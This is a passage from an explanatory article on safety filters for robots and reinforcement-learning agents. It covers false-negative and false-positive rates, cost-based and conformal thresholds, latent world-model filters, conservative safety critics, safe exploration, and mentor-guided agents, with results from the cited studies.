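| Known failures and high disagreement, without separating out chance | 54% | 18% | 28% |
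| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and raised the success rate. The filter that didn't separate ignorance from chance had slightly fewer failures, but it kept the robot from finishing in more than a quarter of runs. Even with UNISafe, one run in five ended in failure, twice a 10% tolerance.

The researchers also trained a robot without a filter, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from its reward. It failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when they varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks. With the UNISafe filter added, the same robot failed in 26% of runs, and in 36% with the varied blocks. A robot trained with a penalty can still accept uncertainty if the reward is high enough, but the filter overrides its action once the uncertainty passes the threshold.

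The hardware test used a robot arm and a Jenga tower. The training data included 720 recordings, 90 of which showed failures. The researchers took 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse and replayed them with a filter switched on. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures only, and in 8% with UNISafe.

This is strong evidence that the filter can stop dangerous actions on a real robot, at least for this tower. But every replayed sequence had ended in a collapse, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter would interrupt a safe one. A person steering the arm could pull out blocks with UNISafe on, though the researchers don't report how often it interrupted needlessly. They also kept the blocks in nearly the same arrangement throughout. The filter can't reliably protect a tower with an entirely different arrangement, though it can detect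 that the tower is unfamiliar and stop the robot.

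## How many safe paths must be refused to stop the unsafe ones?

A filter that blocked everything would have got a perfect score in the Jenga replays, so a designer needs two numbers to judge a filter fairly. The miss rate, usually called the false negative rate, is the share of unsafe paths that the agent accepts. The needless-refusal rate, usually called the false positive rate, is the share of safe paths that it declines.

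Suppose the agent in the fifteen-cell grid makes ten test moves along the top row and then takes the short route only if it hasn't slipped. We can calculate the two error rates from the chance of making ten moves without a slip on each floor.

| | Agent accepts the short route | Agent declines it |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor (unsafe) | 10.7% (missed hazards) | 89.3% |
| Dry floor (safe) | 90.4% | 9.6% (needless refusals) |

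### Moving the threshold

The agent can become stricter or more lenient by changing how many slips it allows, and it can make more test moves before it decides.

| Test moves | Slips allowed | Needless refusals | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.6% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| 20 | 0 | 18.2% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| 40 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

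With 20 test moves, each extra slip the agent allows reduces needless refusals and increases missed hazards. Plotting one error rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve. At one end the agent declines everything, so it misses no hazards but refuses every safe path, and at the other it accepts everything. Statisticians plot the same information as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A stricter threshold only moves the agent along its curve, as a lower α did for the guardrail in the exploding bandit.

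The agent can reduce both kinds of error by collecting more evidence. Requiring ten moves with no slips is a reasonable rule, but requiring 20 moves with at most one slip produces fewer errors of both kinds. With 40 moves and up to two slips, both error rates are below 1%. Each trip by the long route includes four moves to the right along the top row, so five trips provide 20 test moves and take only about ten more moves in total than five trips by the short route.

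These figures assume that the slip rate is either 0.01 or 0.2. At a slip rate of 0.05 the short route is also unsafe, but an agent that allows one slip in 20 moves would accept it 74% of the time. Slip rates just above the tolerance are hard to tell from safe ones, so a miss rate is of little use unless the designer knows which unsafe slip rates it covers.

### What each error costs

To choose a point on the curve, the designer has to compare the costs of the two errors. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to make the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let h be the harm probability of a path. Let L be how much worse it is to come to harm than to have declined, and let D be the cost of declining a path that would have ended well. An agent that accepts has an expected cost of h × L, and one that declines has an expected cost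 of (1 − h) × D. Declining is therefore cheaper if

h × L > (1 − h) × D,

which rearranges to

h > D / (D + L).

A tolerance of 10% is the right threshold if L is nine times D. In the fifteen-cell grid, a needless refusal wastes two moves, so this tolerance suits a designer who thinks that falling into the lava is only as bad as wasting 18 moves. If a fall is as bad as wasting 100 moves, the threshold drops to 2/102, or 2.0%. The agent should then take the long route even on a floor it knows is dry, because the short route there has a 3.0% probability of harm.

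The threshold also depends on the fallback. Suppose there is no top row, so an agent that declines stays put and loses 50 points for missing the goal, while a fall loses it 100 points more than that. The threshold then rises to 50/150, or 33%. A single threshold for every path does not account for such differences. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that a designer can calculate a separate threshold for each case when the penalties vary. It also describes a more practical method: try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest total penalty. This can help when the agent's probabilities are unreliable.

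The designer may prefer to penalize each unsafe path the agent accepts, whether or not it ends in harm. The formula is the same, except that h becomes the probability that the path is unsafe. Suppose the agent starts with a weight of 10% on the slippery floor and slips once in 20 test moves. The weight falls to 3.7%, which equals D/(D + L) when the penalty for a missed hazard is about 26 times the penalty for a needless refusal. If the penalty for a missed hazard is larger than that, the agent should not allow even one slip.

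Counting errors leads to the same conclusion. In 1,000 grids, 100 of them slippery, an agent that stops allowing the one slip misses about six fewer hazards but makes about 149 more needless refusals, or 26 for each additional hazard it catches.

### Why most refusals can be needless

Even an agent with low error rates can be wrong most of the times it declines a path. Suppose 5% of paths are unsafe, and the agent misses 5% of these and declines 10% of the safe ones. Out of 2,000 paths, it declines 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and 190 of the 1,900 safe ones. Two thirds of its 285 refusals are therefore needless.

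This is because safe paths are so much more common than unsafe ones. If only 0.5% of paths were unsafe, 95% of the paths the same filter refused would be safe, compared with under 10% if half of all paths were unsafe. Most moves in a small grid are harmless, which may help explain why the danger classifier that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2019 blocked so many safe moves.

In the first example, five of the 1,715 paths that the agent accepted were unsafe, or 0.3%, compared with 5% without the filter. A person who reviewed only the refusals might miss this improvement, conclude that the filter was useless and switch it off. Whether the improvement is worth refusing 190 safe paths depends on D and L.

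### Setting the threshold from known hazards

It can be hard to agree on how much worse one error is than the other, especially when one can kill someone. A common alternative is to set a limit on the miss rate and then refuse as few safe paths as possible within it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives the example of cancer diagnosis, where telling a patient with cancer that he is healthy is much worse than alarming a healthy one.

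A threshold chosen to miss at most 5% of the known hazards may still miss more than 5% of new ones. Tong and colleagues tested this kind of rule on 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 examples each, and the true error rate was within the limit for only about half of them. When a threshold just meets the limit on the data used to choose it, random variation in that data is about as likely to have made it too lenient as too strict.

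Conformal calibration allows for this by using ranks. The designer collects unsafe examples that were not used in training, and the model gives each one a danger score. Suppose there are 19 examples, and the agent declines every path that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring example. If a new unsafe path comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The agent misses the path only if its score is the lowest of the 20, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%.

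With n examples and a permitted miss rate of δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. There has to be at least one example below which the agent can accept a path, so

n ≥ 1/δ − 1.

Calibrating for a 5% miss rate takes at least 19 unsafe examples, a 1% miss rate at least 99, and a 0.1% miss rate at least 999. A cautious agent may never collect enough, because it avoids the situations that would provide them. Designers can collect them in a simulator, or choose hazards that do little damage. For example, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) used 50 deliberate rice spills to calibrate a robot that pours from bottles.

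What happens with fewer examples? Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prove that a warning system that uses only the ranking of the scores, with T unsafe examples, must give false alarms in at least

1 − (T + 1)δ

of safe cases. With four examples and a 5% miss rate, that is 75%. A new hazard then has a one-in-five chance of ranking below all four examples, so an agent that accepted every path in that lowest position would miss 20% of hazards. To reduce this to 5%, it would have to decline three quarters of those paths at random, including the safe ones. Luo and colleagues suspect that no cleverer rule can avoid this, but they prove it only for rules based on rank.

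They found that about 30 unsafe examples are enough in practice for a 5% miss rate with few false alarms. One test used recordings of real driving in Boston and Singapore and a program that predicts how other vehicles will move. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the system's miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit, and it raised false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations.

The results were less impressive for a simulated robot that picked up objects. When allowed to miss 5% of failed grasps, the system missed 5% and raised false alarms for 11% of successful ones. With a limit of 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms for 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the robot's predictions with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system raised false alarms for 90% to 95% of successful grasps. Conformal calibration can therefore make any score meet a limit on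 missed hazards, but a poor score makes the agent refuse almost everything.

### What the guarantee covers

The 5% figure is an average over all the sets of examples the designer might have collected. With only 19 examples, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that none comes from the tenth of hazards with the lowest scores, in which case the threshold's true miss rate exceeds 10%. Tong and colleagues give a stricter rule that limits the probability of a bad threshold. To be 95% sure that the true miss rate is at most 5%, the designer needs 59 examples (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05).

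Both methods assume that future hazards resemble the examples used for calibration. Conformal calibration requires exchangeability, which means that any order of the examples and the new case is equally likely. The proportion of hazards among all paths can change, because the threshold depends only on the unsafe examples, but the kind of hazard must stay the same. An agent that allows one slip in 20 moves misses 6.9% of floors with a slip rate of 0.2, and 39% of floors with a slip rate of 0.1. If the designer had calibrated it only on the slipperier floors, the guarantee would not apply to the others.

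An agent's planning can also break the assumption. A planner may pick actions because its model overrates them, and calibration examples that come from random actions may not represent those picks.

Misses can also come in clusters. When exchangeability holds only for each new case separately, it limits the chance of missing any one case, but not the chance of missing several together. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one potential collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. They found little sign of clusters in their driving data.

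A safety filter can keep adjusting its threshold as conditions change. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* does this based on observed errors in its safety predictions. This works best when the agent can survive its mistakes, but on the short route, the first observed error could be the fall into the lava.

### The same miss rate with fewer refusals

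If two filters miss hazards at the same rate, the one that refuses fewer safe actions is better. Kim and colleagues made this comparison with a robot arm that tipped an opaque bottle, which was either empty or full of rice. Tipping a full bottle counted as a failure if more than five grains came out. One world model used only a camera, which couldn't show whether the bottle was full until rice appeared. Another also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

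Before calibration, the camera-only model greatly underestimated the risk of spills. In more than half of the cases where the robot's next movements caused a spill, the model had predicted a probability below 20%. Kim and colleagues then used the 50 recorded spills to calibrate both filters for a miss rate of about 12%. The camera-only filter had to stop the robot whenever the predicted probability of a spill reached 2%, while the filter with touch had to stop it only when the probability reached 24%.

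In new tests with 50 full bottles, each filter let the robot spill rice 14% of the time. With 50 empty bottles, which were safe to pour, the filter with touch refused 40% of the pours and the camera-only filter refused 82%. The camera-only filter thus refused about twice as many safe pours to meet nearly the same safety target. Calibration had corrected its overestimates of safety but couldn't supply the missing information about the bottle.

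Extra sensors can help even if the robot has them only during training. Kim and colleagues also had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and tested whether a filter would lift the pan before the wax overheated. A filter that used only a camera lifted it in 15% of trials. When the researchers trained the filter's model to predict infrared images too, which show temperature, it lifted the pan in all 20 trials, still using only the camera. But it tended to do so earlier than a filter that had access to the infrared images, and at more variable temperatures, because it couldn't measure exactly how hot the wax was.

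### How much caution does a representation force?

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (November 2026) proposed a way to measure how many of a safety filter's refusals result from what the world model leaves out. If the model compresses a safe situation and a dangerous one into the same list of numbers, a filter that uses the list must refuse both or neither.

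In recorded data, two images almost never produce exactly the same list of numbers, so Mootz and colleagues sort similar lists and similar actions into groups. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall into a group with at least one unsafe action.

Suppose a record contains 100 safe actions and ten unsafe ones in three cells.

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
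| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

Cells B and C both contain unsafe actions, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both cells to avoid missing any of the ten hazards, so it also refuses the 50 safe actions in them. The general proof uses the same argument. Any such filter that misses no recorded hazard must refuse every cell that contains one, so the share of safe actions it refuses is at least the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

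The example also shows that catching the last hazard can require many more needless refusals. If the designer allows the filter to miss one hazard in ten, the filter can accept cell B, and needless refusals drop from 50% to 20%.

The minimum applies only to filters that treat every action in a cell the same way. A trained classifier can separate safe and unsafe actions within a cell, so it may need fewer refusals. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With very small cells, each action would have its own cell and the overlap would be zero, even if the model had lost vital information. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing representations at the same resolution, but it isn't a fixed property of any of them.

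### Three ways to teach a filter about a block

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated U-shaped maze. A planner steered a ball to a goal past a block whose position changed between episodes. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the separate measurements of the ball's position and speed. When a filter refused an action, the ball braked.

In the first design, the researchers trained the world model without information about safety, then trained a classifier to predict danger from the world model's numbers. In the second, they added safety labels to the world model's own training. The third design left the world model unchanged and used a separate network, trained only on the safety labels, to process the images for the filter. The researchers calibrated all three filters for a miss rate of 2%.

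| | Classifier on the world model | Labels added to the world model's training | Separate safety network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

At almost the same miss rate, the filter with the separate network refused about half as many safe actions as the others. With this filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, the same as with no filter. The share of episodes ending in a wall collision fell from 37% to 6%, and collisions with the block fell from 11% to 1%. The other two filters stopped the planner before it reached most of its goals.

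The third row of the table shows a weakness of calibrating for the average hazard. The filter on the unchanged world model met its target of 2% overall but accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Mootz and colleagues confirmed that this filter missed the effect of the block's position. They tested it on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other, and the filter did not distinguish the scenes in any pair. With safety labels added to the world model's training, the filter classified both scenes correctly in only 10% of pairs, compared with 86% for the filter with the separate network.

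The separate network's advantage was largest at strict thresholds. At a permitted miss rate of 0.2%, its filter refused 28% of safe actions, while the filter on the unchanged world model refused 67%. At a permitted miss rate of 20%, both refused about 4%.

Missing information is one cause of needless refusals, but a classifier can evidently also refuse safe actions because it makes poor use of the information it has. When the researchers gave the same kind of classifier the true positions of the ball and the block, it refused 25.9% of safe actions at the 2% level, more than it did with the separate network's output.

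The comparison covers one maze and one world model. The guarantee applied to random actions, not to those the planner chose. This matters because the filter with the separate network let the ball hit a wall in 6% of episodes, compared with at most 1% for the others. The other two filters may have looked safer partly because they kept the ball from going anywhere.

### Being cautious only where it is useful

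A safety critic is a network that estimates how much harm will follow an action. Since an underestimate can be dangerous, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Training raises the critic's estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the agent's records. The agent therefore tends to avoid behaviour it hasn't tried, and it may reject many safe actions as a result.

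In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this overcaution with the Uncertain Safety Critic, which overestimates harm mainly where it is uncertain. The method estimates epistemic uncertainty, u, from how strongly a recorded example could influence the critic's parameters. It then weights caution by log(1 + u), doubling the weight if the predicted harm is above average. After each update, it also adjusts the estimates for the most uncertain examples towards those for similar examples about which the critic is more confident.

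Bethell and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, in which the agent earned rewards and accumulated a cost for unsafe behaviour. Three of the tasks show the range of results.

| Task | Conservative critic: reward / cost | Uncertain Safety Critic: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals among many hazards | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Press buttons, fewer hazards | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
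| Run within a speed limit | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Compared with the conservative critic, the new method had a higher reward and a lower cost on three of the six tasks. On the others it did better on one measure and worse on the other, although its loss of reward on the simplest driving task was negligible. It had the lowest cost of all the tested methods on only three tasks. Bethell and colleagues report a reduction in violations of about 40%, which is close to the difference between the new method and an agent without a safety critic on the two button-pressing tasks. Costs varied a lot between episodes, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

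The new critic's clearest improvement was in its map of predicted costs around hazards in one driving task. The agent learns which way to steer from how the predicted cost changes between neighbouring positions. The error in these changes was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for an ordinary one and 1.95 for the conservative one. The conservative critic was the best at distinguishing safe areas from unsafe ones, but its estimates were a poor guide for moving between them.

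Reward measures needless refusals only indirectly, and the tests included no count of them. The adjustment towards similar examples could also fail where a hazard looks like its surroundings. In a grid where only the middle row is wet, an agent that borrowed its estimates from the well-tested top row would wrongly treat the middle row as dry.

### What would a perfect filter cost?

All these filters make mistakes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a filter without mistakes would still reduce what an agent can achieve. The paper defines safety as a zero probability of failure.

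Oh and colleagues start from the largest set of states in which an agent can stay safe forever. A perfect filter leaves an action unchanged if the action is certain to keep the agent in this set, and otherwise replaces it with one that is. They prove that an agent trained with such a filter never fails, even during training, and that the best policy it can learn earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe.

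In each state, the filter lets the agent take any safe action it proposes and replaces any other proposal with a safe action. The best total reward is therefore the same as for an agent that could choose only safe actions from the start. The agent needs no information about the filter for this to hold.

The theorem assumes that the agent starts in the safe set, that the environment doesn't change, that rewards are bounded and that a perfect filter exists. Its benchmark is the best agent that takes no risk. In the fifteen-cell grid, a perfect filter forbids the short route on both floors, as the classical shield does. Even on the dry floor, the agent needs two more moves than one with a 10% tolerance. Oh and colleagues would not count these extra moves against the filter, because the short route fails their standard of safety.

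A practical advantage of zero tolerance is that the designer only has to know which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, so the same filter works on both floors without any test moves. With a tolerance between 0 and 1, the slip rate matters, and Heck and colleagues proved that no shield using only past choices can both guarantee safety and never interfere with a safe agent.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. One task was to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a wall, and the other was to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. Before each action, one filter simulated the car taking that action and then switching to a fallback. If the simulated car came safely to a stop, the filter could allow the action. This filter let no violations through in five training runs on each task. The other filter relied on a learned estimate of safety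 and let some violations through, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter.

With either filter, the car's final performance was at least as good as with the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the car with the simulating filter also learned fastest and earned the most reward, probably because it spent less time on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

However, these tasks favoured filtering because the most rewarding behaviour was usually safe. The circle lay entirely inside the wall, and the car could often reach the goal without going near an obstacle. The simulating filter also relied on correct predictions of the car's movements. An agent with an unreliable model can't build a perfect filter from its predictions, so it still has to choose between missing some hazards and refusing some safe paths.

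## What should the agent do after it declines, and how can it learn more safely?

Declining a path makes the agent safer only if what it does instead is safer. Taking the next-best action is the simplest fallback because there is always another action, but the actions may have been ranked by the same model the agent has just judged unreliable. A detour the agent has walked many times is more reliable, if there is one. Stopping, or waiting for a person's answer, is safe only if nothing can harm the agent where it stands.

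Designers often choose the fallback in advance. The method in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* instead learns which emergency action to take. In its gridworld, the final policy had zero probability of entering an unsafe state. Two other methods reached the goal less often and had a high probability of a violation.

### When standing still is dangerous

Suppose rocks fall from the ceiling of the fifteen-cell grid. At every step before the agent reaches the goal, there is a 1% chance that a rock destroys it, wherever it stands.

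| Choice | Harm on the dry floor | Harm on the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 8.6% | 51.7% |
| Long route | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| Wait ten steps for an answer, then take the long route | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| Stand still for 100 steps | 63.4% | 63.4% |

The long route stays within the 10% tolerance, but standing still exceeds it after 11 steps. Asking a person is also a poor choice here unless the answer comes within two steps. If there were no top row, an agent that would otherwise stand still for 100 steps should take the short route even on a floor it knows is slippery. The agent therefore has to compare the path's harm probability with both the tolerance and the harm probability of its best fallback.

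### The agent that never finds out

A safe fallback can prevent the agent from ever learning whether the path it declined was safe. Suppose there are no rocks and only the middle row can be wet, so test moves along the top row provide no information about the middle row. An agent that acts on the worst plausible floor takes the long route every time. After a thousand trips, it still gives the slippery floor a weight of 10%, because none of its moves could change that weight. If the middle row is dry, the agent has wasted two thousand moves. A shield that updates its safety estimate during learning, like the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), would have the same problem if it never received data from the middle row.

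An agent that only maximises its expected reward can also stop exploring too soon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. One always gives half a point. The other has a 50% chance of never giving anything; otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown moment and a full point from then on.

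At the start, the second button has a 25% chance of giving a reward immediately, so it is worth a try. If the agent presses it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops below 1%. With a discount factor of 0.9, one more try is then worth at most 0.455 points per step on average, compared with 0.5 for the first button, so the agent never tries again, even if the second button starts giving rewards on the next step.

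### Exploring only where there is a way back

The agent can collect the missing data more safely by visiting only states it can probably return from. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safe exploration this way in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They point out that most exploration methods assume an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which is false for a robot that can break.

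In their definition, somebody recalls the agent at a random moment. An exploration plan has a safety level of 90% if there is a return policy that would bring the agent home with a probability of at least 90%, averaged over everything the agent considers possible. The same return policy has to cover all of these possibilities, so if the way back is either up or left and the agent doesn't know which, it can't count on returning, even though a way back certainly exists.

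Using the average model doesn't work either. Suppose a door is either always open or always jammed, with equal probability. In the average model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps pushing is sure to get out eventually. In reality it has a 50% chance of being trapped.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a plan with a given safety level exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is quick to check. The agent stays at least as safe as required but declines some plans that meet the requirement.

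They first tested this in grid-worlds where each cell had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of a cell's neighbours only after reaching that cell. In one grid, the agent had an 80% chance of being able to return if it moved east, where there was more to discover. An agent with a lower safety level made the move, but one with a level of 100% refused. In randomly generated grids, safe explorers uncovered a larger share of the map than ordinary ones, which tended to drop into a pit early and stay there.

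In the second test, Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into squares 20 metres wide. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. It started with a rough height map from orbit and measured the terrain more precisely as it drove. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

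| Safety level | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

With the safety level set at 98%, the rover learned about a fifth as much as at 70%. It still learned more than twice as much as the rover with no safety requirement, which soon got stuck in a crater. A level of 100% was impossible on this terrain. A rover that used the average model to check for a way back did as badly as the one with no safety requirement, even at 98%.

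The safety level applies to each plan separately. The algorithm treats the agent's current position as home and makes a new plan after every step, so the risks can add up, as they did with the exploding bandit.

### Optimistic about learning, pessimistic about safety

An agent can explore safely and still learn little if it keeps returning to places it knows well. In *ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that looks for the most informative path among those it can show to be safe. It chooses the policy that maximises

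the expected model uncertainty along the path,

subject to the condition that

the highest expected cost under any plausible model ≤ d.

If entering the lava has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, setting d to 0.1 gives the usual 10% tolerance. The agent is optimistic in the first line, where it assumes the plausible model under which it would learn the most, and pessimistic in the second, where it assumes the worst plausible model.

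This rule solves the problem of the wet middle row. The agent can walk along the top row to the fourth column, step down, and make its last move to the right in the middle row, where a slip only drops it into the goal. This route is no longer than the usual detour and never risks the lava. It also tests the middle row once per trip, so if the whole row is equally wet, the agent gradually learns whether the short route is safe.

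The new data generally rule out some models, so more policies pass the safety test and the agent can explore further. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward. If it sought reward from the start, it might never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the cost limit in every episode and ends up close to the best policy it could reach by expanding the safe set. The proof requires:

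- at least one policy that the designer already knows is safe;
- known rewards and costs;
- dynamics that are smooth in a precise sense, with random noise that follows a bell curve;
- error bars on the model that, with high probability, contain the truth everywhere and at all times.

The number of exploratory episodes the theorem requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

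On two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the agent had no violations during its ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average model had violations but ended with a higher reward. As and colleagues then trained a simulated robot to act on camera images, using an ensemble of neural networks as the plausible models. It had far fewer violations than three rival methods and got slightly less reward than one of them. But violations were counted only after 200,000 steps of practice in which harm carried no penalty. As and colleagues consider safety impractical for a network that starts with random weights and has no other knowledge.

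### Checking a plan against sampled models

Finding the worst plausible model is usually intractable when there are infinitely many. The method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from May 2026, draws M models at random and requires the policy to be safe in all of them:

expected cost under model m ≤ d − Δ, for every m from 1 to M.

The margin Δ covers the difference between the true dynamics and the nearest sample, so the guarantee requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the truth. If each sample has a 1% chance of being close enough, the agent needs 299 samples to be 95% sure of having one (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95). To be equally sure with 30 samples, each would need a chance of about 9.5%. In the paper's formula, this chance shrinks exponentially as the number of state variables grows.

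The method also explores differently. The agent maximises reward from the start, but its path must pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding path is informative enough, the agent takes it. When no safe path is informative enough, exploration ends.

The assumptions resemble those of *ActSafe*. The designer must know a bound on the initial model's error, and at least one policy must be safe, with some margin, under every model within that bound. The agent then stays within the cost limit in every episode with high probability, and its final policy is nearly the best of those it can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. It may never find a better policy if reaching it would require passing through unsafe ones.

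Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples on the pendulum and cart tasks. In five runs of each, the agent never broke the limit, while an agent that checked only the average model broke it. In the main experiments, they drew new random dynamics at every simulated step, which is faster but which the proof does not cover. They also tested a neural-network version on a real remote-controlled car, which had to drive around a stack of tyres, making 60 decisions per second. Starting from a policy trained on recorded drives, the car improved its reward and stayed within the limit in all three runs. It had higher collision costs when it used only the average estimate.

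### Labelling imagined paths

More careful driving can't teach an agent that an unfamiliar red cell is lava. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let the agent imagine entering such a cell and ask a person about it. Their method first learns a model of the environment and then repeats three steps:

1. The program constructs imagined paths of four kinds: those on which its reward models disagree most, those it rates highest, those it rates lowest, and those least like any it has shown before.
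2. A person labels each step of these paths as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. An ensemble of networks learns to predict the labels.

The highest-rated paths can expose mistakes that the agent would otherwise exploit. If the program rates a path through the lava highly, the person can correct the rating before the agent moves.

In one test, the agent trained in the corner of a square opposite a trap, then had to start right next to the trap. With labels on imagined paths, it recognised 100% of the unsafe states and never entered the trap. Two comparison methods used labels only on paths the agent had really taken. Agents trained with those methods recognised none of the unsafe states and failed 75% of the time.

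In these experiments, a program that always gave the correct label took the place of a person. The model of the environment was learned from random behaviour, which can cause harm. Reddy and colleagues suggest learning the model from safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead, or reusing one model for many tasks.

Labels also can't correct a model that is wrong about where actions lead. If the agent's model leaves out slips, the person will see the agent walk steadily along the edge of the lava and may reasonably label every step neutral. The method therefore works better for the red cells than for the uncertain floor.

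### Why an agent that tries everything will destroy itself

Could a cleverer agent do without outside help and still be sure of learning the best behaviour everywhere? Cohen and colleagues argue that such a guarantee is almost certain to destroy or incapacitate the agent. Their argument has three premises:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate. This means that its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from wherever it has ended up.
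- In the real environment, no behaviour brings nearly maximal rewards forever. They call this the No Heaven assumption.
- Situations keep arising in which some course of action would destroy the agent with at least a fixed probability.

Suppose the agent jumps into the lava only a hundred times, perhaps because it has a new body each time. There is a possible environment that looks exactly like the real one until the 101st jump and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart from its experience. If it never jumps again, it will fall short of the best reward in that environment, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent has to keep trying everything.

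If each dangerous action has at least a 1% chance of permanently destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand of them is at most about 0.004%. If it keeps taking such actions forever, its chance of survival is zero.

The only escape is for the third premise to become false, so that the agent can no longer destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because anything in the real world that can't destroy itself has probably lost most of its abilities. They acknowledge that the word doesn't fit a chess program. It also wouldn't fit the agent in the fifteen-cell grid if a wall along the lava made the grid harmless, because the agent could still reach the goal.

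The first premise is the easiest to give up. The agent with two buttons doesn't satisfy it, because it stops trying the second button. An agent can therefore survive if its designer accepts that the agent may miss something better. The theorem also gives no timescale for the destruction.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues guarantee that their agent, Mentee, will eventually perform at least as well as a mentor, but not that it will be optimal. The mentor can be a person or a program that the designer trusts. Mentee lets the mentor choose its action whenever Mentee expects to learn a lot from the result. Since there is only a limited amount to learn, the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

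The experiments placed Mentee in 10-by-10 grids where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe by design, so it can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own beliefs.

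Cohen's pessimistic agent also guards against those mistakes. It adds models in order of probability until their combined weight exceeds, say, 95%, then plans for the worst of them. This avoids a weakness of the guardrail that judges each model separately and excludes the improbable ones. If the agent gives a weight of 0.85 to a dry floor and 0.01 to each of fifteen fatal defects, it has to include eleven of the defects, so it declines the path.

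The agent decides whether to ask for help by randomly drawing one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to its beliefs. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world, and asks for help if the result beats its own worst-case plan by a random margin or if its worst-case plan has a value of zero.

The safety theorem says that for any event that has never happened before, within a chosen limit on complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, though the mentor might. The designer doesn't have to list these events or even think of them. However, the method requires more computation than any real agent could carry out.

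### How often must the agent ask?

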